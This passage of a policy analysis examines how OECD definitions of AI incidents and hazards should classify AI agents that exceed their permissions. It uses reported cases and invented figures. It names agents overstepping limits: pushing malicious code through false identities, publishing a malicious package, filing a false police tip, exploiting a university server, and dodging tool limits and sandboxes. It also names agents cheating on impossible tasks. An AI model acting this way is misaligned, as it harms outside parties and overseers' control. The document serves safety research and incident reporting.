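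Breach counts could actually make some comparisons easier. The petroleum guide converts the number of events into a rate:

Event rate = (number of events ÷ total hours worked) × 200,000

A refinery with three Tier 1 events in 1.5 million hours of work has a rate of 0.4 per 200,000 hours, which it can compare with the rate at a refinery ten times its size. Companies that run agents could calculate a similar rate, because they know how many runs they started. In AISI's test, for example, agents overstepped in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. A monitor that relies on news reports can't calculate this rate because it doesn't know the total number of runs.

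Runs are a poor unit, though, if some last a minute and others several days. One agent took most of the 19 actions in AISI's case, so the rate per run gives a quite different impression from the number of actions. Hours of operation or the number of tool calls might work better. Companies would also need to agree on what counts as a breach, because an operator with strict permissions could otherwise record more breaches than others for the same behaviour.

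### A breach label beside the harm label

Supporters of a breach-based record can answer much of this by keeping the OECD's label and adding a second one. One field would record whether an event was an AI incident, an AI hazard or neither, and the other would record whether the agent exceeded its limits.

The two fields would be independent. The Replit deletion was a breach and, on the broad reading of property harm, also an incident, while the deletion of Emily's promotions might be only a breach.

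This arrangement almost completely addresses the worry about international comparison, because the totals for incidents and hazards would stay the same. It would also keep AISI's case from getting lost among minor clean-up jobs, because a search for breaches would still find it.

The extra label helps much less with the number of small breaches, since somebody still has to write the entries. It also doesn't make strict and lax operators comparable unless the record includes whose limit the agent crossed and how the breach was discovered.

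Recording breaches regardless of harm would also bring back disputes that the OECD's definitions avoid, such as whether Emily's request allowed any deletion or whether the false police tip was "destructive". A register could mark such entries as disputed, much as the AIID records "alleged" harms, but it would have to do so fairly often.

These disputes are much less common when an agent enters an outsider's system without permission. The operator also can't hide such a breach by relaxing its own rules, and the people affected have an interest in hearing about it. The case for mandatory reporting is therefore strongest for these breaches, even before anyone has established harm. If an agent tidies the wrong folder on its owner's computer, an entry in the owner's log is probably enough.

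## How likely harm must be for a breach to count as a hazard

Under the OECD definitions, a breach that caused no harm is a hazard only if it "could plausibly lead" to an AI incident. Anyone who uses the label therefore has to decide how likely the breach was to cause harm, which isn't necessary when breaches are recorded in their own right. The OECD gives neither a minimum probability nor an example of an event that was too unlikely to lead to an incident.

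### "Could plausibly lead" and "could have led"

In ordinary English, "plausible" is stronger than "possible" and weaker than "probable", so it covers a very wide range of likelihoods. Given the facts, a reasonable person could find a plausible outcome believable and still expect a different one.

The OECD's note on near misses widens the range further. It uses the phrase "could have led", which refers to the past and omits "plausibly". Taken literally, the note would count any event that might have caused harm as a near miss, even if the harm depended on a far-fetched chain of events.

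This literal reading is probably wrong. The OECD writes that near misses are "therefore included" under the definition of a hazard, which suggests that they must meet its plausibility standard. A nearby note on AI-related risks also uses "could" without "plausibly", so the drafters may have been abbreviating. Still, a regulator that wanted a low threshold could cite either note. The OECD also describes risk as a combination of probability and severity, but it doesn't say that a hazard can be less probable if the harm would be more severe.

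### Three possible tests

The loosest way to define "plausibly" is a conceivable-harm test. A breach passes if someone can describe a sequence of events, consistent with the known facts, that leads from the breach to a listed harm, even if that sequence is long and unlikely.

Under a one-safeguard test, a breach is a hazard if it would have led to a listed harm if one safeguard had failed. The record keeper has to name that safeguard and explain what would have happened without it.

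This test also has to cover events in which there was no safeguard at all. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested a set of reporting criteria on ten cases. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Nothing stopped them, and it was only luck that they were researchers and not thieves. Excluding such a case because no safeguard had worked would be absurd, so "one safeguard" should mean "at most one".

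Under the strictest test, a breach is a hazard only if harm was highly probable but did not occur. This test comes from aviation.

### What aviation means by high probability

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international rules for investigating air accidents in *Annex 13*. The current edition (2024) defines a serious incident as an incident "involving circumstances indicating that there was a high probability of an accident". An accident generally means that somebody was killed or seriously hurt, or that the aircraft was badly damaged or went missing. According to a note, the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result".

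Investigators don't have to calculate the probability. ICAO gives them two steps:

1. Decide whether there is a credible scenario in which the event would have escalated into an accident.
2. Assess the defences that remained. They were effective if several would have had to fail at once, and limited if there were few or none, or if only "providence" prevented the accident.

An event with a credible accident scenario and limited defences is a serious incident, and any other event is an ordinary incident. Hong Kong's Air Accident Investigation Authority follows the same steps.

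The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Classifying Serious Incidents Based on Attachment C of Annex 13* (2022) gives examples. If the only engine of a small piston aircraft fails, the most credible outcome is a forced landing. Over a city or mountains, damage and injury are very likely, so the failure is a serious incident. If the forced landing is on an airfield, the same failure is an ordinary incident. If two aircraft on a collision course pass within 100 feet of each other and air traffic control notices only at that point, the incident is definitely serious. It probably would not be serious if both crews had followed instructions from their collision-avoidance equipment.

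The bureau explains that the scenario has to be realistic because otherwise every event would look like a potential catastrophe. This is a good argument against the conceivable-harm test. Even a deleted promotional email might have contained a voucher that somebody meant to use, and if the possibility of such a small financial harm were enough, the word "plausibly" would add nothing to the definition.

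However, aviation offers less support for a high threshold than it first appears to. ICAO defines an ordinary incident as any occurrence, short of an accident, that "affects or could affect the safety of operation", with no minimum probability. High probability helps determine which incidents a country has to investigate. The AI hazard is the OECD's general category for potential harm, so its closest equivalent in aviation is an ordinary incident that "could" have affected safety. Requiring high probability is therefore a poor reading of "plausibly", though it would be a sensible way to choose which hazards to investigate.

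### The tests applied to four cases

| Case | Conceivable harm | At most one safeguard away | High probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code that a human maintainer rejected | Hazard | Hazard | Probably a hazard |
| Police tip caught as spam | Hazard | Probably not a hazard | Not a hazard |
| Accepted data-use agreement | Hazard | Not a hazard | Not a hazard |
| Blocked attempt inside a sealed sandbox | Hazard | Not a hazard | Not a hazard |

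The malicious code passes the one-safeguard test because it would have entered a publicly used project if the maintainer had approved it. It probably passes the high-probability test too, at least by aviation's method, because the only other defences were users' caution and AISI's own security alert, which might have come after somebody had installed the code. The agent also considered continuing under a new identity, so the maintainer's refusal might not have stopped it. This second result is only probable because nobody knows how often maintainers approve code like this.

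The police tip was further from causing harm. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, it never reached the unit responsible for vetting. Even if the spam filter had missed it, harm would have required that unit to take seriously an anonymous message that named nobody. The police might dislike this result. Southern reports that they said their safeguards limited the impact but did not diminish the seriousness of an AI system posing as a person with knowledge of a homicide. That is a fair complaint about the agent's conduct, and a breach label would record it, but it doesn't make harm more likely.

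No safeguard stopped the agent from accepting the data-use agreement. Harm could still follow, depending on what the operator does later, but accepting the terms did not make harm likely.

The blocked attempt fails the stricter tests because there was a second barrier in case the first failed. Anthropic now uses a classifier, an automated filter, to detect attempts to aggressively probe or escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. If the classifier missed an attempt in a sealed sandbox, the sandbox would still contain the agent.

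But someone has to check that the sandbox is sealed. In its recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of its sandbox tooling. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. Most of the events in Bouke's audit involved an open route to the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. If such a route exists, the classifier might be the only safeguard, and the same blocked attempt could then be a hazard under the one-safeguard test.

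### Breaches that are neither incident nor hazard

If no listed harm occurred, the tip, the agreement and the blocked attempt are neither incidents nor hazards on the two stricter tests. The same would be true of many of Anthropic's other October cases. For example, several models used link shorteners to get around a length limit on a tool. Southern explains that the limit exists to block attacks such as malicious instructions hidden in web content, so bypassing it could conceivably lead to harm. But if the agent fetches an ordinary page this way, the most credible result is that it reads the page.

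Another case that Southern describes is more worrying. Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw that let it run commands on the university's server, and used those commands to finish its calculations. The most credible outcome was that it would finish the calculations. An aviation investigator might compare this to a twin-engine jet losing one engine in cruise, which the Australian Transport Safety Bureau expects to end in a diversion rather than an accident.

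The jet's engine failure is still an incident, though, and investigators can record it as one. Aviation can use a strict test for serious incidents because events that fail it are still recorded as incidents. The OECD has no category below the hazard, so a strict test would exclude the university case altogether. Both stricter tests would also require judging how close an event came to harm, a judgment the OECD's experts had tried to avoid.

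For these reasons, "plausibly" is best read as requiring only a realistic sequence of events leading to harm, even if more than one safeguard stood in the way. A breach that passes the one-safeguard test is then clearly a hazard, and one that fails it might still be a hazard if the remaining safeguards were weak. On this reading, the link-shortener case is not a hazard, the malicious code case is, and the police tip is a borderline case that depends on how good the vetting was.

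### What the agent believed

In the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July, the prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access. Some people would say that an agent that attacks a company it believes is fictional has only performed badly in an exercise.

Whether an agent believed it was in a test doesn't affect how the event is classified. The OECD's definition does not mention intent, and the 15 systems that ran Claude Mythos 5's booby-trapped package were real whatever the model thought. Gomez and colleagues considered intent among 27 candidate criteria for escalating AI incidents and rejected it, because the decision to escalate doesn't require it and investigators can rarely establish it early. They point out that international health rules apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. An agent's beliefs may be just as hard to establish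 as intent. AISI's evidence so far is mixed, and it cannot yet be certain how far its agent believed it was in a fictional test.

An agent's belief can still be evidence of what it might do next. If an agent attacked a company only because it thought the company was fictional, a more accurate prompt might prevent another attack. That fix is less reassuring if the agent knew the company was real and carried on, as Claude Opus 4.7 did. The unreleased research model stopped once it realised its target was real. Anthropic found this encouraging but said it needed more testing to be sure, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*.

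An innocent mistake doesn't always make future harm less plausible, either. In one of the October cases, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final step of submitting a form. Southern reports that the model submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. An agent that misjudges which button is final could make the same mistake on a form that transfers money.

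The agent's own restraint might also count as a safeguard. ICAO includes the crew and their training among an aircraft's defences, and Anthropic takes a similar view of its models. In September it wrote that the intrusions would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended, but that Claude should "behave appropriately when other layers fail". According to Anthropic, the models in the July cases ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training. That training was therefore one of the few defences left, and it did not stop the model in two of the three cases.

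ICAO tells investigators to ignore defences that failed and consider those that worked. Under that rule, restraint counts in favour of the research model but not the other two. But restraint is a weak defence, and AISI concluded from its own case that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries.

### Whether one breach shows a wider danger

A harmless breach could also be a sign that the same agent would do something worse elsewhere. The OECD allows for this, because a hazard can lie in a system's design or training. On this view, the hazard is the agent's tendency to exceed its permissions in certain situations, and the breach is evidence of that tendency.

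In most of its October cases, Anthropic describes a pattern it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). Anthropic also warned that the same behaviors could do much more damage as models become more capable, according to the Reporter.gr article *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*.

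Zhang and colleagues' experiments support taking harmless breaches seriously. In their simulations, agents exceeded their permissions about as often when doing so would cause direct harm as when it wouldn't. If agents behave the same way outside simulations, a harmless breach is little evidence that the agent would have avoided a harmful one.

Mythos 5 is the clearest candidate for a dangerous disposition. It was responsible for the malicious package, nearly all of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's test and both of the October cases involving paid data. In a related case, one of the ten that Gomez and colleagues include, a coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Nobody has identified the model or the operator, so the case isn't evidence about Mythos 5 in particular.

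A single breach is much weaker evidence. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of 35 runs. The runs were not independent, but even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would range from under 0.1% to about 15%. The result shows that the model can overstep in those conditions, but gives little idea of how often. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behavior is in other contexts.

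A low rate may be enough, though, if people use the agent a lot. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of causing harm in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of at least one harmful run in 1,000 is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 63%

Harm could be very unlikely in any one run but likely over a month of use. Two people who disagree about whether harm is "plausible" may be thinking of different periods, so a record should state whether it concerns one run or the agent's continued use.

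A drawback of treating the disposition as the hazard is that nearly every breach would count as an incident or a hazard, because almost any breach suggests some tendency that could do harm somewhere. The test would then be effectively the same as asking whether harm is conceivable. Totals would also change, because 50 breaches by one model might be evidence of a single hazard.

A reasonable compromise is to record a tendency as a hazard only if it has appeared repeatedly or in different settings and would do harm in a realistic setting. Mythos 5 meets both conditions. Emily's agent, which deleted her promotional messages without asking, clearly meets the second because she uses it on her work email, but one afternoon's deletions don't establish a pattern. If her software supplier required confirmation before every deletion, the agent might still have the tendency, but harm would be much less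 plausible.

### How to count safeguards

Critics of the one-safeguard test could say that its results depend on how people describe the safeguards. If the police department's spam filter and vetting unit count as one safeguard, "screening of tips", its failure would have put the false tip in front of detectives, and the tip could be a hazard. If they count as two, it probably isn't. The same problem arises with the malicious code, which the maintainer refused after a student's warning. That could be one safeguard, "human review", but an agent's operator who wanted to avoid the hazard label could call it two. A company could even take events out of the hazard category by dividing its checks into smaller ones.

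The best reply is to count safeguards by what would make them fail. ICAO tells investigators to consider how robust the remaining defences are as well as how many there are, and treats several defences as effective only if they "needed to coincidently fail". Safeguards that would fail for the same reason should therefore count as one. If the maintainer refused the code because of the student's warning, the warning and the refusal count as one safeguard, since the code might have been accepted without the warning. A spam filter and a person who assesses tips are more likely to fail for different reasons, so they count as two. A company could not raise its count by splitting one check into five if the same mistake could defeat them all.

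This reply removes most of the room for manipulation but still requires judgment, and AI investigators have less information about the safeguards than aviation investigators do. When the Australian Transport Safety Bureau counts an aircraft's second hydraulic system as a defence, it knows that the designers made it independent of the first. AISI did not design the open-source project's review process or choose its maintainer. The Pulse of NH notes that the Philadelphia police did not explain why the tip went to spam. If the spam filter catches every message without a name, it was a robust defence against this one. But if it reacted to a chance feature of the wording, the vetting unit was the only dependable safeguard, and the tip was probably a hazard after all.

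## When a breach without harm is a serious hazard

The OECD calls a hazard serious if it could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster. This depends on the harm a breach could plausibly lead to, so a breach can be a serious hazard even if it caused no harm. Actual harm doesn't necessarily make an incident serious either, and a breach that destroyed a week's work may be only an ordinary incident.

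The OECD doesn't specify where serious harm begins. It calls the assessment "highly context dependent" and lets jurisdictions define seriousness differently, so two governments could both apply the definition correctly and reach different conclusions about the same breach.

Definitions of a "serious" hazard could differ widely if governments based them on existing laws. Gomez and colleagues contrast the $1 billion damage threshold in California's SB 53 with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which applies to financial firms. DORA's thresholds include 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours and a loss of more than €100,000. Neither law grades AI hazards, but their financial thresholds differ by a factor of roughly 10,000.

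### Dimensions of harm

An annex to the OECD paper lists 11 dimensions of harm, drawn from more than 30 frameworks and laws. Some of them, such as whether harm is tangible or quantifiable, describe how easy it is to measure and not how bad it is. Five are more useful for grading a breach:

| Dimension | Criteria in the annex | Breach with a low grade | Breach with a higher grade |
|---|---|---|---|
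| Scope | From an individual to society or the environment | Deleting promotional emails from one inbox | Proposing malicious code to a public software project |
| Geographic scale | From a single entity to global | Changing a file on the user's own computer | Publishing a malicious package that anyone can download |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Deleting a database that has a backup | Copying personal data from a database |
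| Recurrence | One-off or cumulative | Submitting one false form | Submitting false forms every day |
| Timeframe | Short, medium or long term | Taking up a reviewer's afternoon | Leaving a working password where later agents can find it |

Reversibility matters most for critical infrastructure, where a disruption that can be undone never counts as serious. For data, it can have the surprising result that copying private records ranks as more serious than deleting a database, because the owner can restore the database from a backup but nobody can reliably undo the copying. The grade may also depend on facts that have little to do with the agent's conduct. For example, the Replit deletion would have been much worse if there had been no earlier state to restore.

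One of the annex's severity scales runs from hazard through incident, serious incident and accident to catastrophe. It is poor for grading breaches because it ranks every hazard below every incident. A register sorted this way would put a near miss at a power station below a lost invoice. The definitions avoid this problem by separating whether harm occurred from how severe it is.

The annex has no rule for combining the dimensions, so a jurisdiction would have to decide whether an irreversible harm to one person outweighs a reversible harm to thousands.

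### The likeliest harm and the worst harm

Even with an agreed scale, people could grade the same breach differently because they have different outcomes in mind. Suppose a water company asks an agent to work only on its invoices, and the agent uses a password it finds to log in to another server. Nothing bad happens. An investigator then estimates what could have followed, with these invented figures:

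| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 89.9% | €0 | €0 |
| Some invoices lost | 10% | €1,000 | €100 |
| Pumping stations permanently damaged | 0.1% | €10 million | €10,000 |

The most likely harm is the loss of some invoices, which is minor. The worst is damage to the pumping stations, which is serious under a threshold like DORA's €100,000 but not under one like California's $1 billion. The average loss is €10,100. A government that compared this average with DORA's threshold would call the hazard ordinary, even though the damage to the pumping stations, the rarest outcome, accounts for 99% of the average.

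The wording "could plausibly lead to" supports grading a hazard by the worst harm it could plausibly cause. The route to serious harm must be plausible, but it doesn't have to be the most likely one. The risk of losing invoices makes the breach a hazard, and the risk to the pumping stations can make it a serious one.

However, the serious outcome itself has to be plausible, not just conceivable, even if minor harm is plausible. The hazard is serious if the pump controls accept the same password as the server, because the investigator can then describe a realistic route from the breach to the damage. If the 0.1% only reflects a feeling that nothing can be ruled out, the hazard is ordinary.

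Probability enters the OECD's definition of a serious hazard only through the word "plausibly". The paper also describes risk as a function of both probability and severity, which could support grading by average harm, but that description appears in its discussion of potential harm in general. The OECD's illustration also depends on severity. The risk of an explosion at a chemical plant is greater if the plant is in a densely populated area, even though the surrounding population doesn't make an explosion more likely.

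A stronger objection is that many breaches could realistically lead to a bad outcome, so grading them by the worst harm could make "serious" too common to be useful. Aviation investigators avoid this by considering the most credible scenario. A jurisdiction could try to do the same. The OECD lets it define seriousness, but it is unclear whether this includes choosing which plausible outcome to grade. Recording both the most likely harm and the worst one would at least let readers distinguish the water company's breach from one that would probably have damaged the pumps.

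### AISI's assessment of potential harm

AISI assessed its agents' unsanctioned actions by their potential to cause real-world harm, and considered the attempt to insert malicious code into a public project the most serious.

AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, "including cases that targeted real people and organisations". This wording suggests that some of the actions had no such target, so the 19 were not equally dangerous.

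The effects that did occur also show how far actual and potential harm can diverge. Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*, describes three of them:

- **A stranger tested the malicious code** in an isolated container, a closed environment for running software. The agent briefly gained control of the container but got no credentials. On an ordinary laptop, the same test could have exposed the owner's files and passwords.
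- **Code from another run executed in at least 53 containers operated by GitHub.** AISI found no escape from them and no compromise of GitHub's underlying systems. A compromise there could have been very serious, but the containers would have had to fail first.
- **The agent sent five file transfers under false identities,** two of them with malicious contents. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened them, so even the actual harm is slightly uncertain.

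The code that the maintainer rejected is the most likely to count as a serious hazard. But if only a few hobbyists used the project, the code might be an ordinary hazard despite the agent's elaborate deception.

Luck may have limited the damage as well. A reader commenting under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) summarises the technical report and notes that Mythos 5 never solved the challenge in the runs where it overstepped. The reader attributes this to human vigilance, the platform's defences and the agents running out of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Token limits are mainly a matter of budget, so a tester with more money might have given the agents longer to try.

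### Anthropic's "minimal" impact

AISI assessed what its agents' actions could have led to. Anthropic said its October cases had minimal real-world impact, which is an assessment of what did happen. That kind of assessment is useful for deciding whether an event was an AI incident, but of little use for deciding whether it was a serious hazard.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police probably had limited potential for harm too. It named nobody, so the worst realistic result was some wasted police work. The university server on which a Claude model ran commands is harder to assess, because the potential harm depends on what else the server held and what the commands could reach. The hazard was small if the server held only a public analysis tool, but it could have been serious if the server also held medical records, and Anthropic could still have accurately called the impact minimal.

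Grading by actual harm is common. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, for example, uses quantifiable criteria to score the impact of AI incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A near miss might get a very low score on such a scale, even if it could have caused severe harm.

Anthropic's assessments of its models' earlier intrusions rank them differently by consequences than by conduct. In July, it judged that Claude Opus 4.7's entry into a company's database had the most serious impact. In its later alignment assessment, it was most concerned by the misalignment of Claude Mythos 5, which had gone to great lengths to publish a malicious software package. The package probably also ranks first by potential harm, since anyone using the public registry could have installed it.

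### When small hazards add up

Under the OECD's rule, small hazards can accumulate into a serious one. The OECD doesn't specify how many breaches this takes or over what period, but it could happen in at least two ways.

The simplest way for a breach without harm to be a serious hazard is for expected losses to add up over many breaches. In the invented example, lost invoices cost an average of €100 per breach. An agent that made the same mistake 1,000 times a month would therefore cause about €100,000 in expected losses, even if it never reached the pumping stations. That total is roughly DORA's threshold, although no single loss would exceed €1,000.

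Small steps can also combine into one attack. Opening an account under a false name or posting a comment that praises a bug fix may harm nobody, but Mythos 5 did both to get malicious code approved. Someone who graded each action separately could call several of them trivial and miss the serious hazard they formed together.

Repeated breaches by one model should qualify as a serious hazard only if their plausible harms add up to serious harm, or if the breaches together could realistically lead to it. An agent that deletes 10,000 worthless promotional emails has committed many breaches, but the total harm is still slight.

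Record keepers also need to decide which breaches to group. Gomez and colleagues would group incidents that share a technical, contextual or capability-related root cause within a set period. The agents' actions in the AISI case fit this rule well because they occurred over four days in one evaluation and mostly involved one model, and some agents reused what others had left behind. Anthropic's October cases involved several models and many unrelated websites. "Persistence" links most of them, but it is a very broad cause, and even together, a false police tip and an unpaid data fee are not a serious harm.

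Analyses that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October provide better evidence about whether Mythos 5 would repeat its most serious breach (reported in Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. AISI found that it often continued even after being told that its target was a real person unconnected with the test.

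The comparison suggests that the model itself, and not just the test's design, contributed substantially to the attack. But 83% is the rate from one chosen point in one transcript, so it doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would reach that point. AISI also found that other models carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulated tests.

Another attack would be most plausible with the developers' filters off, as they were in AISI's test. AISI stresses that the configurations it tested were not commercially available. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 to invited organisations without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, a related model that is generally available. The test conditions were therefore closer to those organisations' use of the model than to public use.

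Counting accumulated hazards could unfairly penalise popular models, because a model with millions of users will produce more small hazards than one with few users, even if both have the same rate per run. That rate is a better measure for comparing models. The total is easier to justify if the purpose is to protect people, since more use creates more potential harm.

To keep heavy use from triggering constant alarms, Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a baseline for ongoing harms and escalating when their rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally, much as banks monitor fraud losses. The same method could work for small breaches, but the researchers acknowledge that too few AI incidents have been recorded to set reliable baselines and that private developers hold most of the data on how people use their models.

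### Criteria for escalating an incident

The grouping rule is part of Gomez and colleagues' proposal for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The possible outcomes are escalating the incident, issuing an alert so that countries can share information or offer support, and discarding the incident. Gomez and colleagues assessed their criteria against laws as they stood in April 2026.

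They started with 27 possible considerations from AI regulation, incident databases and other fields. To survive, a consideration had to matter to the decision, have a precedent in another framework and be possible to assess with the information available at the time. They kept nine, merged nine into others and rejected nine. Two of those they kept became halves of one criterion, which leaves eight:

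1. **Causation:** AI was a causal factor.
2. **Scope:** no existing legal exclusion applies, such as one for military uses.
3. **Immediate escalation:** the event involves AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the removal of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from its developer's systems, or a loss of developer control.
4. **Pattern:** incidents with a shared root cause are assessed together.
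5. **Harm:** a recognised kind of harm has reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale.
6. **Spread:** containment requires international coordination.
7. **Irreversibility:** permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. **Near miss:** a narrowly averted incident has revealed a weakness that affects other systems or countries.

Deployment environment was one of the factors rejected, because no comparable field uses it in an initial assessment. So a breach during a company's test can qualify as a serious hazard as easily as one in ordinary use.

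Two of the criteria apply before harm occurs. An event on the immediate-escalation list triggers an international response even if no harm has been confirmed. This follows the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report any case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues justify escalating without confirmed harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm. For example, a developer may know that its model helped someone with a weapon but not what that person did next.

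Other near misses normally lead only to an alert. The exposed Moltbook database caused harm at level 2 or 3 but could have caused harm at level 4 or 5 if criminals had found it. It would probably be a serious hazard under the OECD's definition, but the proposed criteria produced an alert, as they did for the agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer after a rejection. AISI's case is similar and would probably also receive an alert, unless three days of unnoticed activity count as a loss of developer control.

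An investigator who recognises an event on the list doesn't have to estimate how likely disaster was, which makes the approach easier to apply. But people could argue over whether a developer has lost control of an agent, and there is no laboratory test to settle the question as there is for smallpox. AISI could stop every run within an hour of the alert, so it still had control in one sense, but for three days it hadn't known that it needed to stop them.

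The criteria for groups of incidents also need improvement. Gomez and colleagues cite non-consensual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 images an hour. They argue that each image might be at level 2 or 3 while the whole pattern reached level 4 or 5. On their quantified scale, however, the case reached level 3 in several categories of harm but level 4 in none, and the scale had no way to combine the scores. A government that wanted to count many small agent breaches as one serious hazard would face the same problem if the breaches threatened different kinds of harm, such as lost data in one case and a privacy violation in another.

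## What the definitions leave unrecorded about autonomous behaviour

An OECD label describes the harm an event caused or could plausibly have caused. Two breaches with the same label can still differ in why the agent was able to exceed its permissions, how many times it did so and how long people took to notice. Anyone trying to prevent the next breach needs to know these details too.

### The agent's tendency and the environment's barriers

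Bouke's *A Competing-Hazards Systematization* models a run as a sequence of steps up to a fixed limit. The run ends if the agent completes its task within the permitted scope, stops safely (by declaring the task impossible or asking a human), or has an effect outside that scope, which Bouke calls an escape. A blocked attempt does not end the run, so the agent can try again.

The chance of an escape at each step is:

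e = a × b

Here a is the probability that the agent attempts something out of scope, and b is the probability that such an attempt takes effect. Suppose one agent works behind strong barriers and another works with none, with these invented figures:

| | Guarded agent | Unguarded agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an out-of-scope attempt at each step (a) | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Chance that an attempt takes effect (b) | 0.05 | 1 |
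| Chance of an escape at each step (e) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Chance of an escape within 20 steps | 33% | 33% |
| Average number of blocked attempts in that time | About 6 | 0 |
| Chance of an escape within 20 steps if the agents swapped environments | Almost 100% | 2% |

The 33% is 1 − (1 − 0.02)^20, which assumes nothing else ends the run. If each agent escaped and deleted the same file, both events would get the same OECD label. But the guarded agent tries to exceed its permissions in two of every five steps, and only the barriers keep it from succeeding that often. Its developer should change the agent through training or clearer instructions. The unguarded agent rarely oversteps, and its operator could prevent most escapes by isolating it better, narrowing its permissions or removing exposed passwords.

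Bouke's model and the OECD use the word "hazard" differently. In Bouke's model, a hazard is the probability that something happens at a given step if the run has not already ended. The OECD's AI hazard is a class of events and circumstances. An escape hazard of 0.02 therefore does not indicate whether harm is plausible, because an agent that escapes might only delete a promotional email.

An agent is also less likely to escape if it is ready to stop. If the guarded agent also had an 8% chance of stopping safely at each step, its chance of escaping within 20 steps would fall from 33% to about 18%, and would never exceed 20% however long the run lasted. An agent that is not ready to stop will almost certainly escape if it has an impossible task and the run is long enough. In ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that nobody can complete honestly, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini found that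 GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one group of tasks, but on only 9% when it could flag a task for a human. Bouke cautions that this option may have reduced the agent's attempts to cheat as well as encouraging it to stop.

The two probabilities are not fixed traits of the agent and its environment. An agent may try more often if it sees an open route or has just been refused, and the chance of success depends on what it tries. Settings such as reasoning effort also matter. Bouke estimates from a chart in OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion that almost no agents used the improvised message board at the three lowest levels of reasoning effort, compared with about 7% at the highest. Because an agent might behave differently in a new environment, the table's figures for swapped environments are only rough guides.

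Some experiments record both attempts and effects. Yu, Carroll and Bentley found that agents built on one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In another experiment that Bouke cites, agents attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs (92%) and succeeded in three (12%). The second group would look much better behaved if judged only by its effects, although it attempted prohibited actions slightly more often.

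Most published evidence doesn't allow this comparison. Bouke audited 102 evaluations of agents and found that only 23 distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones even partly, while 58 did not record safe stopping at all. None published everything needed to estimate the full model. Of the 22 incident reports in the audit, five omit whether the agent stopped. Only one shows whether the agent had a way to stop, because Claude Opus 4.6's abort command failed. Bouke chose the audit questions to suit the model, so an author with another theory might have found different gaps, but anyone deciding whether to retrain an agent or repair its sandbox would want most of this information.

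*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) assigns one root cause to each of the 244 verified incidents it analyses. If a report names several causes, the paper uses the one closest to the agent's decision. This is reasonable for a project that tries to reproduce agents' failures, but it emphasises the agent's role and could hide another cause that mattered just as much, such as an open network connection.

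### One event or many

The OECD's phrase "series of events" allows a record keeper to treat AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions as one AI hazard, or the intrusion by about 700 agents into Hugging Face as one AI incident. But it doesn't require this. Each action is also an "event", so 19 records would be equally faithful to the text. The choice can change a total several times over:

| Case | Grouped by shared cause | Grouped by target or episode | By run or agent | By action |
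|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | 1 | 1 | 10 runs | 19 |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 1 | 1 | About 700 agents | Not reported |
| Anthropic's four intrusions | 1, if the cause is unintended internet access | 4 | At least 7 runs | Not reported |

Sidhu and colleagues say the field has yet to settle when a single incident begins and ends, and whether a failure should count once or many times if it recurs or affects people across many separate deployments of a model.

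Researchers who combine records have had to choose a rule for counting incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* treats one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident, and includes later investigations, lawsuits and fines in it. California's lawsuit would therefore not count as a separate incident from the Hugging Face intrusion. When it is unclear whether two records describe the same incident, the paper keeps them separate, because merging them wrongly would erase an incident, while failing to merge them would only leave a duplicate. This is a sensible way to avoid losing information, but it tends to inflate totals.

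Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, also combine reports of the same event, and give a whole campaign one record however many files or victims it involves. Removing duplicates reduced their 602 candidates to 487 records. They warn that two incidents with equal weight in their statistics may have affected very different numbers of people.

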